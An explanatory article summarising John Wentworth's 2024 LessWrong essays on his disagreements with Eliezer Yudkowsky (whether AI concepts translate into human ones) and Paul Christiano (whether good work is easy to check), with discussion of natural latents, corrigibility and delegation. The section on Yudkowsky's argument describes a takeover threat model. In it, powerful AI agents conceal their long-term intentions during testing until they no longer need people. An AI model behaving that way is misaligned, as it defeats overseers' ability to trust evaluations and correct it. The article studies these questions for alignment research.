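# John Wentworth's "AI Model Delta" posts: where he differs from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano

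## What a "delta" is, and whose views are compared

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers in the field disagree widely about how likely it is to succeed. Their disagreements cover so many topics (how fast AI will improve, whether anyone can inspect its workings, whom to trust with the research) that it is often hard to tell where two people's views first diverge.

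In June 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published two short essays on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* appeared on 10 June and *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* two days later. Wentworth uses "delta" to mean one or a few local differences in belief that account for most of two people's disagreements once the effects are followed through each person's model of the world. He thinks his delta with Eliezer Yudkowsky is whether AI systems will represent the world in concepts that translate into human ones, and his delta with Paul Christiano is whether solutions to problems are generally easy to check.

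### The three researchers

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years. He regards catastrophe as close to certain. As Wentworth retells the reasoning, somebody will build AI agents far more powerful than people, and people will then have almost no bargaining power. The outcome will depend on whether the agents' goals match human interests, and Yudkowsky expects they will not.

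Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and earlier helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human feedback. He was much more hopeful, at least in the writing available to Wentworth. In Wentworth's account, Christiano expects AI to improve relatively smoothly. He also expects things to go well mostly because people will delegate alignment work, having AI systems do the research needed to make later systems safe. One commenter cautioned that Christiano had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after taking a job with the US government, so his published views lagged behind his current ones.

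Wentworth's views fall between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's, but much closer to Yudkowsky's. He does not trust delegation or expect smooth progress. He thinks the efficiency of AI algorithms will jump by several orders of magnitude soon after AI systems surpass people at designing numerical algorithms. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects most human concepts to have a usable counterpart inside an advanced AI, which would leave several technical approaches viable that would otherwise be hopeless. The LessWrong moderator who promoted the first essay found the comparison more interesting because Wentworth and Yudkowsky are normally thought of as "roughly on the same page".

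### Two programs and one parameter

Wentworth explains a delta by picturing each person's model of the world as a running program. When someone learns that today is cloudy, their program sets its "weather" variable to "cloudy" at that point in the run. Now suppose two people's programs are identical except that one parameter is 5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Because that parameter feeds into other calculations, and those feed into further ones, the two people can end up with different beliefs about many things. Wentworth argues that if they want to understand each other, they should look for that parameter.

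An invented example shows how much can depend on one parameter. Ana and Ben live in a town where ten people have caught a new disease. They agree that each round of infection takes a week, that 4% of cases need a hospital bed, that the hospital has 100 beds, and that the schools will close if those beds fill up. They disagree only about how many other people each patient infects, which Ana thinks is 5 and Ben thinks is 0.3. Both calculate the new cases in week *n* as 10 × *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the disputed number.

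| | Ana (*r* = 5) | Ben (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in week 1 | 50 | 3 |
| New cases in week 4 | 6,250 | about 0.08 |
| Beds needed for week 4's cases | 250 | practically none |
| Schools | close | stay open |

They agree about education policy and about how well the hospital copes under pressure, though somebody who overheard them arguing about the schools might think otherwise. Their disputes over the schools, the beds and the case numbers all come from *r*, so they could argue over each in turn without settling any of them.

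Wentworth calls such a difference "small" because few places in the program differ, even though neither the gap between 5 and 0.3 nor its effects are small.

For readers who know causal models, Wentworth also describes a delta as one or a few do() operations that make one person's model basically match another's. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model lists variables and the rules by which some determine others. The operation do(*X* = *x*) sets the variable *X* to the value *x*, disconnects it from whatever normally determines it, leaves all the other rules alone, and recalculates everything downstream. Applying do(*r* = 0.3) to Ana's model turns every entry in her column into Ben's. In both essays, Wentworth follows this procedure with his own model. He changes one belief, works out the consequences, and compares the result with what he understands Yudkowsky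 or Christiano to think.

A match like this is some evidence, but not proof, that the changed parameter is where two people actually disagree. Suppose Ben agrees with Ana that each patient infects five others, but believes that the ten positive tests were all mistaken. He then starts from zero cases instead of ten, and his forecasts for the month are almost the same as before: no epidemic, empty beds, open schools. Ana could set *r* to 0.3, reproduce nearly everything Ben predicts, and still be wrong about what he believes. She would find out at the next real outbreak, when Ben would forecast an epidemic. So when Wentworth reports that his model with one change basically looks like Yudkowsky's, he has found a change that would be enough to produce the disagreement, but it may not be the actual cause. Several commenters disputed that it is.

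### Cruxes and the Intellectual Turing Test

LessWrong users already analyzed disagreements in terms of cruxes, which are beliefs whose reversal would change one's conclusion. Wentworth writes that he doesn't naturally think in cruxes and that the delta is a similar concept that suits him better.

A crux need not be part of a delta, because it concerns only one person's reasons for one conclusion. A delta is between two people and is supposed to cover most of what they disagree about. In the town example, Ana's belief that 4% of cases need a bed is a crux for her conclusion about the schools. If she came to think that the figure was 1%, she would expect week 4 to require about 63 beds, fewer than the hospital has, and would conclude that the schools stay open. But this belief is not part of her delta with Ben, who also thinks the figure is 4%. If she changed it, she would happen to agree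 with him about the schools, but they would still disagree by thousands of cases about the size of the epidemic.

Double crux is a discussion method in which two people look for a crux they share. In the example, *r* would qualify, because Ana would expect open schools if she accepted 0.3, and Ben would expect closed ones if he accepted 5. Double crux may therefore arrive at the same belief as the delta, but it starts from a single disputed conclusion and needs both people to take part, whereas one person can draft a delta alone. Wentworth drafted both of his alone and labelled them "best guess".

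To pass an Intellectual Turing Test, a person must state an opponent's view so well that the people who hold it accept it as theirs. Wentworth says in both posts that he is not attempting this and will keep using his own usual frames. The posts therefore describe, in his terms, what he would have to believe to reach conclusions like Yudkowsky's or Christiano's, and either man might put it quite differently.

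One attraction of deltas is that they demand less of people than double crux or the Turing test. A LessWrong reviewer, looking back at the posts, thought that double crux is demanding because it is hard to identify the change that would move both sides, and that the Turing test requires people to put aside too much of who they are and what they think. The reviewer came away understanding both Wentworth and Christiano better, assuming Wentworth had summarised Christiano well.

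### The two claims

The first claim relies on the term *ontology*, which here means the set of concepts a mind uses to represent the world. Two minds can have different ontologies even when they are looking at the same thing. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quoted an example from an earlier report on the problem, in which people might think of the world as solid bodies and fluids while an AI thinks of it as atoms and the void. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that many different minds, including AI systems, converge on much the same high-level concepts, so that human concepts can be translated into an AI's.

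Wentworth claims that Yudkowsky basically rejects this hypothesis and expects AI systems to have ontologies fundamentally alien to human ones, at least where it matters. Such a mismatch would matter, for instance, to anyone trying to build in *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, because a designer can hardly give a system a goal that cannot be expressed in the system's concepts.

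Wentworth puts maybe 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right here. He also writes that if natural abstraction fails, a 99% probability of doom is entirely reasonable. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 10–20% chance of catastrophe from this possibility alone. He gives no estimate of the risk in a world where the concepts do translate.

The second claim depends on the difference between *verification*, which is checking whether a proposed solution is good, and *generation*, which is producing one. Filling in a sudoku grid, for example, may take half an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits. People who are optimistic about AI often hope that safety research will be like this, so that humans can recognise good work they could not have done themselves.

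Wentworth claims that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense, which would make delegation workable nearly everywhere, including in alignment research. Wentworth considers this somewhat stronger than the slogan Christiano has sometimes used, that verification is easier than generation. The slogan can be true of a problem even when both are very hard.

Wentworth is much more confident this time. He gives "approximately-zero probability" to Christiano being basically right, and thinks Christiano is "completely out to lunch". That probability applies only to the general belief about checking. In the same passage, Wentworth puts a significantly nonzero probability on people successfully handing most alignment work to AI systems, though he doesn't expect this to usually work.

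Wentworth assigns a near-zero probability to the considered view of a leading researcher in his own field, which is remarkable. A commenter objected that the post did not come close to supporting this. Wentworth replied that the point of the post had not been to convince people of the claim. That is a fair description of what he wrote, but it means readers know how confident he is without knowing most of his reasons.

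### Reception

Both posts drew a large audience for LessWrong. A listing on the site shows 279 points and 107 comments for the Yudkowsky post, and 196 points and 75 comments for the Christiano post. Readers asked for similar posts about Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy and other alignment researchers.

LessWrong's moderators curated both posts, meaning they chose to promote them to all the site's readers. The moderator who curated *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* praised its simplicity, thought it captured much of the difference between Wentworth and Christiano fairly accurately, and invited someone from the other side to respond. The responses were unenthusiastic, and the moderator wondered whether curating "a relatively loose pointer" had been a mistake. The moderator still gave at least a 35% chance that, if everyone was alive in five years and the public understood Christiano's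 outlook much better, the post would look like a pretty good guide to where Christiano differs from many others.

Each year LessWrong also holds a retrospective review, in which members reassess posts from the year before last and vote for the fifty or so that have lasted best. Neither delta post seems to have reached the top fifty for 2024, since neither appears among LessWrong's summaries of the winners. Those summaries do include another of Wentworth's essays, which complains that alignment researchers work on easy problems and avoid the hard ones. The review also prompted Wentworth to write a substantive answer to a comment that Yudkowsky had left under the first delta post a year and a half earlier.

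During the original discussion, a reader asked Wentworth whether writing the comparisons was changing his positions. "Mostly not," he answered. He had known about both deltas for at least a couple of years, and was mainly explaining things he had long since taken into account.

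## Will AI think in human concepts? The difference from Yudkowsky

Wentworth's usual example of a concept that any mind would need is the energy of a gas. Molecules in a box collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any error in an observer's estimate of their speeds. Wentworth explains in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), an annual account of his research, that the observer can soon predict only what follows from the gas's total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Unless a superintelligence knows exactly how every molecule started out, it faces the same limit as a physics student, so both will end up tracking energy however differently their minds work.

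The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea to everyday concepts such as trees and dogs. The case for energy is fairly easy to accept, but it is much harder to tell whether the hypothesis also covers the concepts people would need to tell an AI what they want.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to define exactly what makes a concept natural, and their candidate is the *natural latent*. A latent variable is one that an observer infers rather than sees directly, such as the bias of a coin. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent Λ natural over two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions.

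The first condition, *mediation*, is that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The other condition, *redundancy*, is that an observer can work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature nearly meets both conditions in a gas, because any small region gives nearly the same reading and distant regions have nothing else in common. The earlier essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives another example, in which the parts are individual dogs and Λ is the general properties of dogs.

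Suppose, for example, that Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. If the first batch contains 700 heads, she should expect about 700 in the second. But if she already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, she learns nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because she can usually estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either batch alone. The standard error of an estimate from 1,000 flips is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016. Two single flips would not satisfy redundancy, because one flip reveals very little about the bias.

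Wentworth and Lorell quantify the approximation using a simpler variable than the bias, which is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that either side could come up more often.

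In the paper's main theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which must satisfy mediation. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short. Bob's latent accounts for every connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it must contain any information that both of them carry. If each part alone determines Alice's latent, then both parts carry it, so Bob's latent contains it too. Conversely, Bob can use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee must also hold for those choices, so each part alone must determine her latent. The result is also robust to small errors. In Carol's case, it implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side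 won the first batch.

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this is the sort of guarantee Wentworth wants. But the guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, at least about the two parts, and people want advanced AI partly because it will predict things better than they do. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought that much better prediction would require different concepts, and compared human concepts to those of a four-year-old who divides the world into Good people and Evil people. An adult can understand that division and still see that it has little to do with how governments work. Wentworth and Lorell make a more hopeful comparison, to Newton's physics. Where the old theory predicted correctly, its natural latents carry over into any newer theory that explains the same observations.

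The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the translation. Bob's latent might determine Alice's only through a calculation too large for anyone to write down. As Wentworth shows in his own argument about doom, a translation can exist and still be too long to be useful.

Earlier versions of the mathematics had a more basic problem. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who shared Wentworth's hope for the programme, questioned him about it at length and was unimpressed. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), Soares complained that a central theorem held only for infinitely many variables and so could not explain a concept like "window". "There are only finitely many windows!" he wrote. He also thought that Wentworth had oversold the results. Someone who called the theorems "my math", presumably Wentworth, conceded in a reply that he had underestimated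 how hard it would be to extend them to finite cases, but doubted that this fully explained Soares's impression.

The 2025 theorem needs only two variables and allows for approximation, which answers the objection about infinity. It doesn't show that "window" is a natural latent. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as a first foothold and lists questions they leave open, including how a mind would represent the information they pick out.

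### The argument for doom

Item 33 of Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* concerns GPT-3, a language model of the time. He wrote that its contents were "very likely, incredibly alien", and that little of its thinking would translate into human thoughts even if researchers could see past the numbers. Wentworth takes this as a succinct rejection of natural abstraction, and works out what would follow if it were right:

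1. People build AI agents that are too powerful to bargain with.
2. No faithful and robust translation of human concepts into the agents' ontology is possible. It might, for instance, be too long to fit inside the system.
3. Every method of alignment that needs such a translation therefore fails.
4. The agents' concepts grow more alien as the agents become more powerful.
5. People die as soon as one of these agents acts on the world forcefully enough for the translation to break down.

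Step 3 rules out most of the field's hopes. Developers could not give an agent human values, or get it to follow instructions as people mean them, because it could not represent those values or meanings. Corrigibility would fail too, unless it were so natural a concept that even a very alien mind would have it, which Wentworth describes as one of Yudkowsky's hopes. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, would yield rough correlations that broke down in new situations. Even an agent that valued keeping humans around would value its own version of "humans", and might replace people with something that fit that version but took fewer resources.

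Wentworth adds that the agents would be intelligent enough to foresee that their goals would eventually diverge from human ones. They would therefore have a reason to hide their long-term intentions until they no longer needed people, so good behaviour in testing would offer little reassurance.

Wentworth calls step 2 oversimplified. In such a world, he would actually expect a translation to exist but be very long, so developers would need very high precision to instil it. This weakens the argument more than he acknowledges. The methods in step 3 fail outright if translation is impossible, but if it is merely long, whether they work depends on its length and on how precise training can be. Wentworth estimates neither, and leaves the matter to "a whole other long discussion".

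### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

One commenter did not see how step 2 could be true of a system able to outwit people, since it would surely have to understand them. Wentworth answered with a deliberately extreme example, an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. It simulates the fields that make up people, so it can predict what they will say and do. But it never uses the concepts "person", "company" or "approval" in its reasoning, so anyone who wanted to give it a goal would have to specify that goal in terms of quantum fields.

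The commenter replied that physicists who know relativity can still do ordinary mechanics problems without it. The AI could likewise switch to human concepts when that was useful, and people could ask it whether something would count as "the company" and get accurate answers. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, asked why it would do this. An AI taking an exam could predict which answers the grader would give marks for, without considering what the questions meant. If told to improve a company in a way people would accept, it would pursue that goal as expressed in its own concepts, which might differ from the human ones in unfamiliar situations.

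Another participant described how this could go wrong. If developers train the AI to match a philosopher's judgements, it might learn what the philosopher believes, or it might instead learn to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room or the contents of the computer memory that stores the philosopher's books. All three give the same answers during training. Once the philosopher leaves, the air and the memory no longer carry any philosophy, but the AI keeps optimizing for whatever it learned.

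A sceptic objected that developers test their systems on data held back from training, and that a company whose product failed in this way would lose money and fix it. The reply was that held-back data comes from the same source and contains the same coincidences. It doesn't include what the philosopher *would* have said about situations that no philosopher ever judged.

I think the sceptic was right, however, that the example depends on an extraordinary amount of knowledge as well as on alien concepts.

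Only a system with spare computing power could track every transistor. A system with less would have good reason to model the philosopher more compactly, in terms of beliefs and intentions. The example's defender accepted that the outcome depends on what the system's design and training incline it to learn. The quantum-field AI example therefore shows what could go wrong if natural abstraction fails, but gives no reason to think it does.

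A more general answer to the objection is that an AI can predict a concept without aiming at it. One commenter contrasted an AI that can predict how people would rate an outcome with an AI whose goal is to bring about outcomes they rate highly. The commenter knows that their neighbour would be delighted to receive $10,000, but the neighbour has no way to make the commenter want to hand it over. Any AI that predicts people well will be able to predict their ratings, but developers would have to instil the goal. Yudkowsky separately doubts that current training can reliably do that, even when the AI has the right concept.

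### Yudkowsky's three grades

Yudkowsky replied under the post a day after it appeared, with a much milder view than item 33. He expected some overlap between human and AI concepts used purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things. He expected the largest differences in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind using them as well as the outside world.

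Yudkowsky's example was "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. It might sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He conceded that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI, but he called human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. If he is right, an AI could share thousands of concepts with people and still lack the ones that matter most for alignment.

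Another participant listed "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Human values seem reflective too, because many of them concern people's own experiences, such as pain and delight, or their wish for some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot only wants to minimize the amount of blue in the universe, its goal concerns the robot itself only insofar as the robot is blue.

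But an AI can have reasons to learn a reflective concept from the outside. One commenter pointed out that human behaviour also depends on what goes on inside people, so a system that predicts it efficiently will probably represent people's values, including those they struggle to put into words. Similarly, knowing the correct answer helps someone predict students' mistakes in mathematics. The commenter saw little reason to expect the AI to adopt those values as its own.

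Wentworth replied along similar lines about eighteen months later, for LessWrong's review of 2024. He agreed that an AI would not use the concept "easy to understand" as people do, though it might need the concept to predict them. Developers could still use it, he thought, as long as they did not expect the AI to "magically care" about it. He also thought the issue mattered less than Yudkowsky supposed, because he would first use a strong AI for hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded human minds, and these tasks should need few reflective concepts. This is plausible for the technical core of such a project, but it is less obvious that an AI could run uploaded people *well* without some grasp of what they would object to.

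### Is corrigibility a reflective concept?

Wentworth had also come to suspect that corrigibility is not reflective. Yudkowsky's description of it is reflective, because it has an AI imagine that it is building another AI and might make mistakes, then ask how it would want that AI to behave. But the behaviour itself might have a simpler description, and Wentworth and Lorell had proposed one in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025).

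Someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if they still have to go and buy cocoa powder, a melted oven or a smashed carton of eggs would be a serious problem. The cake is a *terminal* goal because they want it for its own sake, while buying cocoa is an *instrumental* goal because they do it only for the sake of the cake. Instrumental goals therefore come with an unstated condition, which is to avoid wrecking whatever else the larger plan needs.

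The condition requires more in a restaurant. A chef whose only terminal goal is the restaurant's success avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools while baking a cake, because the chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order. Other chefs are working too, so the chef puts the eggs back where the others expect them or tells them where the eggs are. Being predictable, keeping others informed and leaving their options open are a large part of what researchers want from a corrigible AI.

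Wentworth and Lorell then suggest dropping the terminal goal. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost anything anyone might do in the restaurant. An AI that treated all its goals as instrumental, and avoided interfering with such resources, might stay out of everyone's way whatever they wanted.

One commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they already share a goal. Agents who know they want the same thing will naturally keep each other informed, but this gives an AI no reason to respect people who want something else. The commenter predicted that such an AI would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The authors' side replied that the AI would do so only if this did not interfere with other plans, and that it would keep the batteries available for others. This reply assumes that almost every plan requires the things humans need. As another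 reader remarked, the chefs' rules do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The argument makes it more plausible that corrigibility has a simple, non-reflective core, but this core protects those who share the project, and people would still have to make sure they were included.

### What the evidence covers

The thread also includes an early dispute over whether results from sparse autoencoders support Wentworth's view. These tools split a network's activity into many candidate concepts, called features. Shortly before the 2024 thread, Anthropic had applied them to its Claude Sonnet model and OpenAI had applied them to GPT-4. One commenter thought the results were "pretty conclusive evidence" for Wentworth, since most of the features looked like familiar human ideas. Claude Sonnet, for example, associated the Golden Gate Bridge with Alcatraz, San Francisco, other bridges and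 tourist destinations.

The OpenAI paper's first author disagreed, and warned that people were overrating how well humans could explain the features. A good explanation has to predict when a feature will be active as well as describe the cases where it is. The team had found a unit in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it was inactive for most occurrences of the word and responded instead to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". Other features responded to scattered words in financial news for no reason anyone could identify. Even with 16 million features, the GPT-4 autoencoder captured only the equivalent of about 10% of the model's training compute, by the author's estimate. The author considered the results weak evidence in either direction.

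That caution seems right, and the bridge example would not count against Yudkowsky's view anyway, since he expected some overlap on outside objects of that kind. The commenter also reported features related to alignment. These would bear on actions and reflective concepts, but a loose match between a feature and its label would be most misleading there. Both models had also learned from human writing, as the commenter acknowledged, so some resemblance was to be expected.

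Wentworth and Lorell rely on broader evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Engineers can merge separately trained networks into one that works, and Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that modern networks largely arrive at common representations. The research on networks dates from 2023 and 2024, so it predates today's models. It also mostly supports overlap on predictive concepts, because a general similarity between two networks doesn't establish whether they agree about actions or about themselves. Agreement among AI systems also doesn't imply agreement with people. The commenter who compared human concepts to those of a four-year-old expected powerful AIs to converge on concepts quite unlike ours.

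Wentworth and Lorell tried to apply the theory themselves in late 2023 and early 2024. They spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for instance by moving one person's head. It did not work very well, and Wentworth later called it a major mistake because they learned so little from it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* outlines a better test, which is to train networks of several designs on images or video of the real world and look for structures that recur in all of them. At the end of 2025, Wentworth still described that line of work as wide open.

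## Is good work easy to check? The difference from Christiano

Wentworth thinks most things in his house are worse than they need to be. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he looks at his keyboard, water bottle, flip-flops, refrigerator and sink. If he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually expect to find a fault he had never noticed that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers who don't notice a fault won't pay more for a product without it, so manufacturers have no reason to fix it.

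Wentworth believes Christiano would expect such faults to be rare, because he thinks Christiano considers solutions generally easy to check. Unlike Wentworth, one reader reported that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever design choices the reader would never have thought of. Wentworth considered his view very testable but said that testing it would take a lot of work, since it makes weak claims about many products. He and Christiano had already argued at length about one of those products.

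### A test with an air conditioner

In 2022 Wentworth complained about a top-rated portable air conditioner on Amazon. It had a single hose, which blew hot air out of the window. That air came from the room, so warm air leaked in from outside to replace it. A two-hose model avoids this by drawing in outdoor air, heating it and blowing it back out. Wentworth thought buyers noticed the cold air in front of the machine but not the warm air entering elsewhere.

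Christiano agreed that one hose was worse, but not by as much. He estimated the share of the cooling that the incoming air undoes as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

The exhaust carries out heat in proportion to the denominator, and the replacement air brings heat back in proportion to the numerator. Christiano put the loss at 25–30% when cooling a room from 90°F to 80°F, so two hoses should keep the room 33–43% further below the outdoor temperature than one. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth said he would test this on his own air conditioner. He expected an improvement of at least 50%, and most likely about 100%.

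Wentworth attached a second hose made of cardboard and measured an improvement of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, so both men were wrong. But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so the machine hadn't caused most of the difference he measured. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* therefore compares the room with its own temperature when the machine was off. By that measure, the machine on high cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, about the doubling he had expected. Christiano's formula also gave a large improvement once Wentworth put in the real exhaust temperature, which was much lower than Christiano had assumed.

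The doubling depends on the correction for the cool room. Wentworth ran the machine-off test in the evening, when it was a few degrees cooler outside. Subtracting 13.1°F from each of the original indoor–outdoor differences gives an improvement of about 60% on the high setting and 30% on the low one. Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of his revised analysis because he had thrown out the analysis he had committed to beforehand.

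A commenter who had designed consumer products objected that engineers know about such improvements but have to work within limits on price, parts and packaging. Two-hose models were already on sale, and the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day. Wentworth answered that a hose costs at most $20 in a shop and the machine costs $300–500, so packaging could hardly explain why the second hose was missing.

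The episode suggests that buyers can overlook a real fault, and that even people with thermometers may struggle to measure it. It is weak evidence about how common such faults are, because Wentworth picked this product as an example of a bad one. Sam Marks, another participant, suggested that a proper test would examine many top-rated products for side effects that customers missed. Christiano thought the dispute had little bearing on alignment and saw it as a small correction to a habit of exaggerating how badly society works.

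### Four consequences

If Wentworth adopted the belief he attributes to Christiano, four of his other views would change.

If checking were easy, people could have AI systems do alignment research, keep the good work and reject the rest. Wentworth expects the people delegating to be the bottleneck. They don't fully understand what they want or know which details deserve attention, so the research would come back with flaws as easy to miss as those in his house. He doubts the law would help much either. In a comment on *Preregistration*, he wrote that making AI companies liable for the damage their systems cause would work well if people generally noticed problems. If they don't, he expects liability mostly to produce AI systems whose harms are too subtle for anyone to sue over.

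HCH is Christiano's idealised model of delegation taken to its limit. Suppose someone asks a person whether a town should build a bridge. The person passes questions about traffic, cost and the riverbed to copies of themselves, who may pass on smaller questions in turn, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Each person then combines the answers they receive and sends the result back up. One commenter stressed that HCH is a definition for thought experiments and that nobody could build it, though a single AI system might imitate its answers. If delegation is basically sound, there is no reason not to repeat it. Wentworth says his main response is to "run away screaming". He thinks each level adds another person who has to judge other people's answers.

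Wentworth similarly expects large organisations to be deeply dysfunctional, and guesses that Christiano considers them mostly efficient and reasonably good at serving their customers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who broadly sided with Christiano in the thread, wrote that large bureaucracies have obvious, fixable problems but often do better than small organisations. He also doubted that they resemble groups of AI systems closely enough to matter. Wentworth's own evidence doesn't fully fit his explanation. He reports that most of the software engineers he knows at big technology companies are well aware that their software is terrible, and blame the company's structure and incentives. These engineers can check the work, so the problem is either that their customers can't or that their managers don't act on what the engineers know.

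The difference also affects forecasts of how suddenly AI will improve. If users can tell that software is needlessly slow, somebody has probably made the easy improvements already. Slowness that users can't detect will persist, leaving large gains for whoever can find them. Wentworth therefore forecasts that AI algorithms will become several orders of magnitude (at least a hundredfold) more efficient soon after AI systems can, without help, develop, analyze and code numerical algorithms better than people. One commenter thought this depended more on how much better than people those systems would be than on how easy work is to check. Weaker systems might also make many of the improvements first.

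In any case, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or a hundredfold in about 22 months. This isn't a direct measure of what Wentworth forecast, because cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce costs.

AI systems have met only part of his condition. They can devise new algorithms. An Anthropic model produced the proof behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which improves on running times that many computer scientists had thought impossible to beat. But for one of the two problems, the running time falls only from *n*² to *n*^1.9992, where *n* is the size of the input. Ignoring constant factors, that would not double the speed until *n* reached 2^1250, which is far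 larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. AI systems are further behind in practical engineering. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Wentworth's forecast is therefore still untested.

### Easy, easier, and complete

Participants in the thread often argued past each other because they were discussing three different claims:

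- Checking a solution is easy.
- Checking a solution is easier than producing one.
- People can check every property of a solution that matters.

Shah objected that he and Christiano claim only that checking work is easier than producing it, whereas Wentworth's post is about whether checking is easy. Shah said a refrigerator's hidden faults would matter to him only if building a better one from scratch were easier than noticing them. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* about smartphones, which are much easier to choose than to build.

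Another commenter applied this to chairs, arguing that anyone can sit on a chair and tell whether it is comfortable, but few people can make one. Wentworth replied that he had often sat at a desk for a long time before noticing that his neck was sore. The chair, desk and screen had put it at an awkward angle, and he had adjusted without thinking. The commenter accepted that some aspects of comfort are hard to check but pointed out that others are obvious, such as whether the chair has a backrest. Wentworth agreed and said this was the problem, because a buyer can easily get someone to make a chair with all the obvious good features, but those are not the only features that matter.

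So the chair supports Shah's comparison, but it also shows that a buyer can miss something important. The comparison also has exceptions. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and would take years to test. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that such cases generally arise because producers can stick to methods they understand, while checkers have to deal with whatever they are given.

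Some parts of a single project can be harder to check than others. A programmer in the thread found it hard to take over half-finished code after a colleague had added one step to it, but easy to review the colleague's finished feature. Judging whether the company should have built the feature at all was harder than reviewing it.

Shah's weaker claim may not be enough to make delegation safe. If solving an alignment problem would take people 500 years and checking an AI's solution would take them 50, checking would be ten times easier, but they still couldn't finish in time. But people who did the research themselves could also miss their own mistakes, so the difficulty of checking isn't always a reason to prefer human work.

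### What complexity theory can show

Some people defend the claim that checking is easier with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables has 2^100 possible assignments, but a computer can quickly check whether a particular one makes the formula true. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

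This doesn't show that solutions to problems in general are easy to check, because solutions to NP problems are quick to check by definition. Wentworth thinks that most real problems aren't in NP. If he wants the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, he can't write a program that recognises the right one. Even a perfect simulation of him wouldn't be enough, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as what he values. A mathematical proof from an AI that one refrigerator was best wouldn't help either, since he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

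A commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a formal problem, so it isn't outside NP in the complexity theorist's sense. Counting all the assignments that satisfy a logical formula is a formal problem, and experts believe it is hard to check. A machine with enough computing power could do it by trying every assignment, but it couldn't choose the best refrigerator until someone specified what makes one best. The comment corrects Wentworth's terminology but supports his conclusion that people often don't know what to check for.

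Sometimes people know what to check for but lack the information. Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers must all do their part correctly for an expensive product to work. His part is the "backup yellow connector widget". The product fails, and he wants to know whether he did his job properly.

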